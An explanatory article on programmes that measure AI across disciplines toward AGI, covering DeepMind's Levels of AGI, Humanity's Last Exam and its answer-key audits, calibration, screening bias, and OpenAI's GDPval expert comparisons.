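# Measuring AI across academic and professional disciplines to track progress toward AGI

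## What a measurement programme for general AI would measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ on the exact threshold. A measurement programme is a planned, repeated effort to test AI systems across many fields, in which specialists from each field write the questions, set the tasks or judge the answers. Universities, AI companies and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, have built or proposed such programmes, and some present the results as a measure of how close AGI is.

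### Why test so broadly

Part of the demand for measurement comes from claims of AGI that nobody can check. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by welcoming the audience to the AGI era. When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research association, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no definition, test or threshold in either.

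The society also collected Astra's published scores, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap does not prove that Astra is better at mathematics than at computer work. Still, each score on its own would give a very different impression of Astra's abilities.

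The other reason is that success in one field is weak evidence of success in another. A person who has passed the bar exam can almost certainly read a train timetable, so examiners don't test for it. Such inferences often fail for AI systems, whose uneven pattern of strengths is called a jagged profile. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that answers one prompt correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to a prompt that looks much the same. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. If performance can differ like this between similar tasks, a score in law is a poor guide to ability in medicine.

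### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called *items*, with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a model earns credit for each problem when its final answer exactly matches the stored one. The *construct* is the ability that the testers want to measure. For GSM8K it is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly, so testers use the score as a proxy.

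*Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. A high GSM8K score is good evidence that a model can solve school word problems but poor evidence that it could do a mathematician's job. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), evaluators therefore begin by stating their claim. They must also decide whether it is about a criterion, which is a result they can measure directly, or a construct such as reasoning.

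A benchmark can lack validity in ways that are easy to miss. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score would not predict how well it calculates with large ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a broader objection that the AI researcher François Chollet raised in 2019. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason.

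A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people, under stated conditions, on the same items the AI is given. An example is the average score of 200 nurses who had one hour and no internet access. The score that counts as "human level" depends on the group and the conditions.

*Contamination* occurs when test items or their answers appear in a system's training data or in material it can look up. For example, an exam paper posted online may end up in the next model's training data. The usual defence is to use *held-out items*, which testers keep private. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST launched a programme that withholds its test data from developers, starting with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

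A test is *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a system must work out without instructions, may have become saturated within months. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions) adapted to OpenAI's models, but 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the test's makers do not regard saturating it as proof of AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

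Practice lags well behind this vocabulary. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 32.4% offered a comparison with a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In January 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation were "only beginning to emerge".

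### Levels of AGI

What a programme should test depends on what its designers mean by AGI. If they mean a machine that can hold down a job, they need samples of work, but an exam is no use if they mean a conscious machine. The most detailed attempt to sort out the definitions is Google DeepMind's *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which compares nine existing ones and proposes a scheme called Levels of AGI.

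"Levels of AGI" rejects several definitions of AGI because they are hard to measure. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, mostly measures how easily people are fooled. Definitions that require consciousness fail because scientists have no agreed way to detect it. The paper draws six principles from the remaining definitions. A definition should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works. It should cover both breadth and quality of performance. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks (such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help), while physical tasks are optional. Showing the ability in a test is enough, so legal or social barriers to using the system do not count against it. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life. The definition should also include stages of progress toward AGI rather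 than a single endpoint.

The resulting grid has a row for each level of performance, or depth, and two columns, one for narrow systems and one for general systems. The examples come from the paper, and its rating of chatbots dates from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
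| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; chatbots on short essays and simple code | not yet achieved |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4, Exceptional (first named "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | the game programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
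| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

A general system is rated at the level it meets or exceeds on most cognitive tasks, so excelling in a few fields does not raise its rating. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at writing short essays but Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

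The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question. English writing, for instance, is compared with the writing of literate, fluent adults. Taken literally, this rule means that hardly any person would count as Competent across most tasks, since a median surgeon is not also a median translator and tax adviser.

The grid also places rival definitions of AGI on one scale. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that chatbots were already AGI because they could take on such a wide range of tasks. That definition corresponds to Emerging. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to popularise the term, described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which fits Competent. OpenAI's definition, which concerns paid work, is near Exceptional. Two people can therefore agree about a system and its test results but disagree about whether AGI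 has arrived, because they define it differently.

Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark for the scheme. They left open which tasks should count, whether some should be compulsory, and what share a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably short of 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

They did describe how evidence would support or refute a claim. Testers can refute one fairly easily by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Supporting one takes a large and varied benchmark that testers keep adding to until the remaining failures are too odd to matter in practice. They left undecided whether the people in the human baseline may use tools, but they note that the informative comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids.

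The weakest part of the DeepMind grid is probably its generality column. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and their own paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposes graded levels. The complaint has some force for a programme meant to track progress, because the grid cannot record a change as large as a system going from competence in a tenth of all fields to competence in a third.

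### Three other bars

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from DeepMind, treats a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have" as the milestone. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

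These definitions differ in substance. No well-educated adult can do most of the paid work in an economy, so a system could meet the first definition and still fall far short of the third. Conceivably, a system could also meet the third but not the first, if it did most jobs well but lacked some ability that every adult has. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

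### Three ways to divide the territory

No programme can test everything, so its designers need to choose what to sample from. They can use academic disciplines such as chemistry, law and history, as do MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known collections of exam questions. They can use occupations and the tasks within them, which suits anyone who holds OpenAI's definition of AGI. They can also use cognitive abilities. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and the OECD's rating scales also compare AI with human abilities.

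The first map is not based on a definition of AGI in the way the other two are. Its appeal is largely practical, because universities and licensing boards have already written the questions. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks drew on human exams and other existing sources.

A physician's work shows how much the choice matters. Under the disciplinary map, medicine becomes a set of questions like those in a licensing exam. A typical question gives a patient's age, symptoms and test results and asks for the diagnosis. Such questions test a great deal of knowledge and some reasoning from it, at low cost and with clear right answers. But they already supply the relevant facts, so they don't test whether an AI can find these out from a real patient, who may forget to mention a medicine or play down how much they drink.

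The occupational map starts from what physicians produce in a working week, such as a referral letter, a discharge summary or a treatment plan. Other physicians can compare the AI's version with a colleague's. This is much closer to the job, and it also tests judgement about what to leave out. But it favours work that results in a document. Calming a frightened family or noticing over several months that a treatment is failing is hard to turn into a test task, and a programme that excludes physical skills cannot measure examining a patient by hand. Physicians also cannot tell from a poor discharge summary alone whether the cause was missing knowledge, careless reading or a failure to ask.

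The third map is better at identifying the causes of failure. It would test separately whether a system can interpret a scan, reason from symptoms to a diagnosis, understand what a patient is feeling, and recognise when a case needs a specialist. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, failed repeatedly at a chess-endgame task even though it had already loaded chess software that could have checked whether its positions were valid. The paper attributes the failure to a lack of metacognition, since the agent did not reconsider and change its method.

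Medicine itself has almost no place in this map. Burnell and colleagues list medical knowledge as one of eight examples of domain knowledge, which is part of semantic memory, which is in turn part of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude specialised, economically valuable know-how from their measure. A system could therefore do well on every faculty and still not know the right dose of a drug. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to performance on practical work, and they want any system tested on the actual workflow before anyone deploys it.

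Programmes have so far gathered evidence from exam questions written by academic specialists, professional work that experts judge blind, long professional tasks that AI agents carry out with tools, cognitive tests that samples of people also take, and the OECD's ratings by expert panels. Records of how AI performs in real use provide a check on all of these.

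## Exam questions written by academic specialists

An exam is the easiest way to test an AI system in many academic fields at once, because a computer can mark thousands of short answers against a key. The first such exam to become a standard was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020. It contains 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

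Students collected MMLU's questions from practice exams and other material already online. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9% of them right. By 2024 MMLU was saturated. The leading models scored above 90%, according to Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which traces how harder exams have replaced earlier ones. Faulty questions explain part of the remaining gap, since Aryo Gema and colleagues later estimated that 6.5% of the questions contain an error.

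The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Hendrycks directs, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, then set out to write an exam that would last longer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) present the result, *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), as the last closed academic exam that AI systems should need. In a closed exam, each question has a single correct answer, fixed in advance.

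### How the organisers made the exam

The organisers began with an open call to specialists, offering $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. Each question had to be original and precise, with an answer that other specialists would accept and that nobody could find through a quick web search. One accepted question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another gives a verse of the Psalms in Hebrew and asks for a list of its closed syllables, based on recent research into how medieval readers pronounced the text.

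Contributors had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. If a question called for an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, since it might have guessed. The *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed this check.

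Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then read the remaining questions. Each question received one to three reviews, and its author revised it in response. This left about 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and experts they had trained chose the final questions. Reviewers did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. That is rarely enough time to check more than the wording of a doctoral-level question, so the accuracy of the answer key depended heavily on the question writers.

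HLE had 3,000 questions when Phan and colleagues launched it in January 2025. The organisers then paid members of the public to report errors. They also removed questions that a model could answer only with a search engine and whose answers were easy to find. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* dates the final version, with 2,500 questions, to 3 April 2025. The organisers keep other questions private. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones in training.

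### Marking and calibration

About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options, and the others ask for a short exact answer. The model must explain its reasoning, give a final answer and state its confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model, o3-mini, then compares the final answer with the correct one, accepting equivalent forms such as a fraction in place of a decimal. It ignores the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by a bad argument gets full credit.

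The stated confidence is for measuring *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers that it gives with 70% confidence are correct. To compute the error, testers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each group:

calibration error = √( Σ (nᵢ / N) × (aᵢ − cᵢ)² )

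Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i, N is the total number of answers, aᵢ is the share of answers in the group that are correct, and cᵢ is the group's average confidence. If a model's stated confidence were 90% on every question and 10% of its answers were correct, its error would be 80 percentage points.

The launch results were close to that. OpenAI's o1 answered 8.0% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 83 points, so it must have assigned near-certainty to most of its wrong answers. Accuracy and calibration have since improved at different rates. In Scale AI's results of 1 May 2026, reproduced in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, but its calibration error was 51 points, compared with 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro may therefore have been the better model for someone who has to decide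 when to trust an answer.

### Scores since the launch

The table below gives selected scores. The first three are from the *Nature* paper, and the May 2026 figures are from Scale AI. The February 2026 score is from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), and the August 2026 score is from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Date | Model | Accuracy | Tools |
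|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | no |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | no |
| August 2025 (model's release) | GPT-5 | 25.3% | no |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | no |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | no |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | no |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | no |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | yes |

Astra's score does not show that it was ahead of Claude Fable 5, because Astra had tools. The tools in this setting are usually web search and code execution, which help a great deal. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with them. Tools also change what the exam measures, because a model with a search engine can look up an obscure fact it never learned and might find the exam's published answers.

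Smaller differences in method also matter. Some testers leave out the 14% of questions that include an image. Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5 at its maximum reasoning effort, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so the 55.5% score applies to that configuration. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.6 points lower, a difference that chance alone can easily produce on a test of 2,500 questions.

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Without tools, the models in the table passed it a few months after that. The organisers separate the models tested after the launch from the earlier ones, because the developers of the later models could have seen the public questions. Contamination may therefore explain some of the rise, though nobody has shown how much.

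Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original HLE as a legacy test. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, divided equally between reasoning and knowledge, which models answer without tools.

### What screening does to the score

Contributors to HLE had thrown out the questions that o1 got right, so its starting score of 8% does not mean that it could answer only 8% of the questions that specialists might ask. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that the low starting scores are "partially by design".

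Screening out the questions a model answers correctly lowers its score more when the model is consistent. If a model always answers the same 300 of 1,000 questions correctly and always fails the other 700, screening removes those 300 and the model scores zero on the rest. If it instead has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, about 700 questions remain after one screening run. The model will still score about 30% on them, because screening has shortened the exam without making it harder.

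Real models are somewhere in between. If *m* is a model's average chance of answering correctly and *v* is the variance of that chance from question to question, its expected score after one screening run is

*m* − *v* / (1 − *m*)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 10% chance on the other half. Its average is 30% and the variance is 0.04, so the formula gives about 24%. HLE's screening was much stricter, because a text question with an exact answer passed only if six models all answered it incorrectly. If all six had these same chances on each question and their errors were independent, only about 270 of the 1,000 questions would survive. Each model would then score about 11% on the surviving questions, compared with 30% on the full pool.

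Screening questions against particular models also makes comparisons between models less fair. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% at launch and o1 scored 7.8%. But o1 was on the screening panel and o3-mini was not, so contributors had removed questions that o1 could answer while leaving in some that only o3-mini could. A new model as able as o1, but with different gaps in its knowledge, would probably also have scored higher than o1. The first few points of progress on such an exam are therefore weak evidence of improvement, but an increase from 8% to more than 50% is far too large for screening to explain.

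SuperGPQA, another graduate-level exam, shows how much scores depend on the choice of questions. A team from ByteDance and the research group M-A-P released it in February 2025. They also used AI models to help filter the questions, but did not require every model to fail a question for it to be included. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on SuperGPQA and 8.5% on HLE's text questions. Either score could be reported as a measure of the model's graduate-level knowledge.

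### Wrong answers in the key

Screening also concentrates mistakes. If the author of a question has the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly will seem to fail, and the question will pass the screening. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the screening models can answer 85% of the other 950, about 142 sound questions get through, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 5% among the submissions to 26% in the exam. These numbers are invented, but the share of questions that gets through is about the same as in HLE's own screening.

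The organisers looked for such errors themselves. They recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve a sample of questions, and discussed each disagreement with the question's author until they agreed. They used the first round to find and fix common faults, then repeated the process on a new sample. Each sample had 200 questions according to the *Nature* paper and 300 according to the preprint. They estimate that experts would disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions.

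FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published a higher estimate of the error rate in July 2025. It used its own literature-search agent and independent experts to check the answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed work contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

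In reply, the organisers commissioned their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, which found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when one reviewer's objection was enough to count a question as faulty, and they argue that FutureHouse's method was close to this. In several cases, a single reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that showed the official answer was right. They add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which nobody can look up, and that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option.

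The first of these points is good and probably explains much of the gap between the two figures. The other two are weaker. If an answer depends on an unpublished experiment, outsiders cannot tell a hard question from a mistaken one. And "most plausible" is a lower standard than the organisers set for contributors, who had to supply questions with unambiguous answers. Even if only 18% of the questions are doubtful, that is a lot when the leading models' scores are a point or two apart.

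The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and 1,143 repaired questions passed a second check. The remaining 689 are listed as uncertain.

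More than 668 of HLE's questions are good, because some of the 1,143 repaired questions had faults only in their worked solutions, which don't affect a model's score. The uncertain group exists partly because the auditors attempted repairs only in mathematics and the sciences they could check reliably, so most humanities questions went unresolved.

The scores give a better idea of how much of the exam was flawed. GPT-5.2 rose from 33.4% on the original text-only exam to 43.3% on the corrected one. On the questions where the auditors had changed the wording or the answer, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. For that 38-point gain to raise the overall score by 10 points, those questions must make up about a quarter of the exam. This is not quite the share of wrong answers, because some of the repairs were to formatting, but it is much closer to FutureHouse's estimate than to 15.4%.

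GPT-5.2 also did better on the repaired questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. This would be expected if many of them were fairly easy and had passed the screening only because their original answers were wrong. Alternatively, because AI models helped to flag the errors and suggest the repairs, the new key may have shifted toward the answers that models tend to give. Alibaba develops AI models and has no obvious interest in making the exam harder.

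The faulty questions distorted the models' scores more than their ranking. After the corrections, no model in the paper's main results overtook another on the full exam. Calibration changed considerably, however. On the repaired questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 points to 28, so a good part of its apparent overconfidence came from correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key.

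These errors also limit how high a system can score honestly. If 15% of the key's answers are wrong, a system that always answered correctly would score about 85%, and if a quarter are wrong, about 75%. Claude Fable 5's 55.5% is therefore closer to saturation than it seems. *AI models are nearing "Last Exam of Humanity"* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports a prediction by Calvin Zhang of Scale AI that some models could reach 100% within months or a year. A score of 100% on the original questions would be a strong sign that the model had memorised the key.

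### Whether human experts score 90%

News reports often compare these results with a score of about 90% for human experts. Live Science, for example, attributes this score to experts "in their respective domains" without citing a source. The organisers do not appear to have measured it, and neither version of their paper reports a human baseline. Students in the audits solved questions in full, but their job was to find errors in the answer key.

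The figure is also hard to reconcile with the audits. If experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the questions, even experts who were always right would score below 90%. The number may come from MMLU, for which Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%. They didn't measure that directly either, but used the scores of people at the 95th percentile on the exams that supplied the questions, and educated guesses where they had no scores.

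A real human baseline for HLE would be expensive, and the organisers would first have to decide whom to test. A single professor sitting the whole exam would probably score very low, since it covers more than a hundred subjects. A large team might do very well if each question went to the best-placed specialist. A professor who answered only the questions in her own discipline would fall between these extremes, because even an ornithologist who studies birdsong may know nothing about the tendons in a hummingbird's tail. According to the *Nature* paper, the results show a marked gap between AI systems and the "expert human frontier". That may well have been true at launch, but without a human score nobody can say how large the gap was or whether it has closed.

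### How much of academia the exam covers

HLE's overall score depends heavily on mathematics, which supplies 41% of the questions. Biology and medicine supply 11%, the humanities and social sciences together 9%, and engineering 4%. A 10-point improvement in mathematics raises a model's total by about 4 points, while the same improvement across the humanities and social sciences raises it by less than 1.

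HLE's launch results show how an overall score can hide differences between subjects. On text questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and DeepSeek-R1 8.5%. In mathematics o3-mini led by 18.6% to 9.1%, but in the humanities R1 led by 10.4% to 5.2%. If all eight subject groups counted equally, o3-mini's overall lead would shrink from about 5 points to 1.5. The humanities gap amounts to only about ten questions, and HLE has too few questions outside mathematics to establish whether R1 is better in the humanities.

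SuperGPQA is better suited to a programme that wants results by discipline. It has 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate disciplines, with at least 50 in each, and includes fields that most exams neglect, such as agriculture and light industry. HLE has on average fewer than 25 questions per subject. But even 50 questions give only a rough estimate. If a model gets 60% of them right, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points, so a programme could distinguish a strong discipline from a weak one but would miss most year-to-year changes. A margin of 5 points would require nearly 400 questions per discipline, or more than 100,000 in total. Specialists would have to write and check them all, and HLE's organisers had trouble checking 2,500.

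A benchmark can cover more disciplines without testing more kinds of ability. For example, multiple-choice questions in forestry and constitutional law both require a model to pick the best option from a list.

### What closed questions leave out

The cognitive scientists Katherine Collins and Joshua Tenenbaum object that closed questions leave out much of what scholars do. HLE's instructions required reviewers to give zero to questions that begin "Give a proof of" or "Explain why", because a computer cannot mark the answers reliably. Questions about what is ethical also scored zero. These rules exclude the central task of a moral philosopher and a good deal of what mathematicians and historians do.

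A historian who studies a famine has to decide which question about it is worth asking, find the records, judge which of them to believe, and defend her interpretation against other historians' criticism. An exam could test whether she knows the date of a grain decree or the name of the official who signed it. She would need such facts for her work, but knowing them all would not be enough to write a good book about the famine.

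The case for closed questions is mostly practical. Anyone can rerun the exam on a new model for little money and get nearly the same result, unlike with a panel of historians reading essays. A low score is also informative if the answer key is correct, because a system that cannot answer specialists' factual questions will probably struggle with research that depends on that knowledge. A high score, however, does not show that the system can do such research.

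*Humanity's Last Exam* largely agrees, stating that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI. The exam does not test whether AI systems can do original research, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites one example, AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

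A hard exam doesn't measure how reliably a model handles easy questions, so Kelly and colleagues, who work mainly at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of individual prompts correctly and got at least one prompt right in every family, but on average they answered all four correctly in only 85.8% of families. Most errors were on visual perception tasks, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

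## Professional work judged blind by experts

Most professional work cannot be graded against an answer key, because there is more than one good way to do it. Two accountants, for example, can prepare different but equally good budgets. An expert can still judge a machine's work by comparing it with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI used such comparisons in GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product (GDP) and released in September 2025.

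### How OpenAI chose the occupations and tasks

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used economic statistics to choose the occupations in *GDPval*. They took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, including government, manufacturing and finance. Within each sector, they looked for the five computer-based occupations with the largest total wages. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's occupation database, and had GPT-4o label each task as digital or not. An occupation counted as computer-based if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight on tasks that are relevant, important and frequent.

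This left 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year, including software developers, social workers, film editors and real estate brokers. The digital requirement limits which jobs can represent a sector, so manufacturing is represented by workers such as industrial engineers and not by machine operators.

OpenAI then recruited professionals to write the tasks. They needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and had 14 on average. About one in ten applicants passed the screening. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a *deliverable*, the finished work that the expert produced. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a customer, using a price list and international standards available online. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports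 into a report on an insurance claim.

Other professionals reviewed each task at least three times to check that it resembled real work in the occupation and that a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the 2025 scores come from these. According to the paper, an expert takes seven hours on average to complete a task, but a few very long tasks raise the average, and half of the tasks in the full set take four hours or less.

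### Wins, ties and losses

A grader from the same occupation sees the request, the reference files and two unlabelled deliverables, one from the human expert and one from the model. The model wins if the grader prefers its work, loses if the grader prefers the human's, and ties if the two seem equally good. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three graders judge each result, for nearly 2,000 comparisons per model.

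The blinding was imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the files but didn't change the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok's output occasionally included its name, so some graders could probably tell which deliverable came from an AI. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt the models.

Two different scores come out of these comparisons. The *win rate* counts only wins, while *wins plus ties* counts every case in which the model's work was at least as good as the human's. Suppose that graders compare each of two imaginary models with human experts 100 times:

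| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | Wins plus ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30% | 70% |
| Model B | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45% | 55% |

Model A scores much higher than Model B on wins plus ties, but much lower on wins alone. Both models are level with the professionals, because each wins exactly as often as it loses. A journalist could truthfully report that Model A equals or beats professionals 70% of the time, or that it beats them 30% of the time. When there are ties, a model that is only as good as the professionals will score above 50% on wins plus ties and below 50% on wins alone.

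### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best model in the 2025 paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts and lost the other 52.4%. The preprint described this as "just over half" of the tasks, which Patwardhan and colleagues corrected to "just under half" in the conference version.

A table in the paper gives GPT-5 a "win rate" of 39.0%, and the text next to it defines a win as a case where the grader rates the model's work better than the human's. But CoinGeek's report on the launch, *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*, gives 38.8% for wins and ties together. Wins alone cannot exceed wins plus ties, so the 39.0% almost certainly includes ties, which would make the table's label wrong. The measure also affects how fast progress seems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, GPT-5's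 score was either double or triple GPT-4o's, depending on the metric.

Scores rose quickly after that. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro led with 74%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 71%. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, split these scores into 60% wins and 14% ties for GPT-5.2 Pro, and 50% wins and 21% ties for GPT-5.2. The Pro version therefore leads by 3 points if ties count and by 10 if only wins do. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, calls GPT-5.2's 70.9% a win rate, but that figure includes ties, and the model won only about half of its comparisons. Still, on these tasks graders preferred both models' work to that of experienced professionals far more often than the reverse.

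OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the company reported a 6.2-point gain over its predecessor on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up to the original test. That gain compares two OpenAI models, so it does not show how either compares with a professional.

Outsiders can follow newer models on a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Brand and Burnham described it in February, an AI judge compared the models' work on the 220 public tasks only with other models' work, not with a human's. These comparisons give each model an Elo score, the kind of rating that ranks chess players by whom they beat. *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a 10-point lead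 over another should win about 51% of their comparisons, so the three are practically level.

### How often graders agree

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each judgement a value *H*: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable,

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders who make opposite choices score 0, and a win paired with a tie scores 0.5. Agreement between human experts averaged 70.8% on this scale, compared with the 50% expected if two graders each tossed a coin between win and loss.

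In a second check, OpenAI asked other experts to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of their ratings favored the model's work over the human's. The most common rating was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

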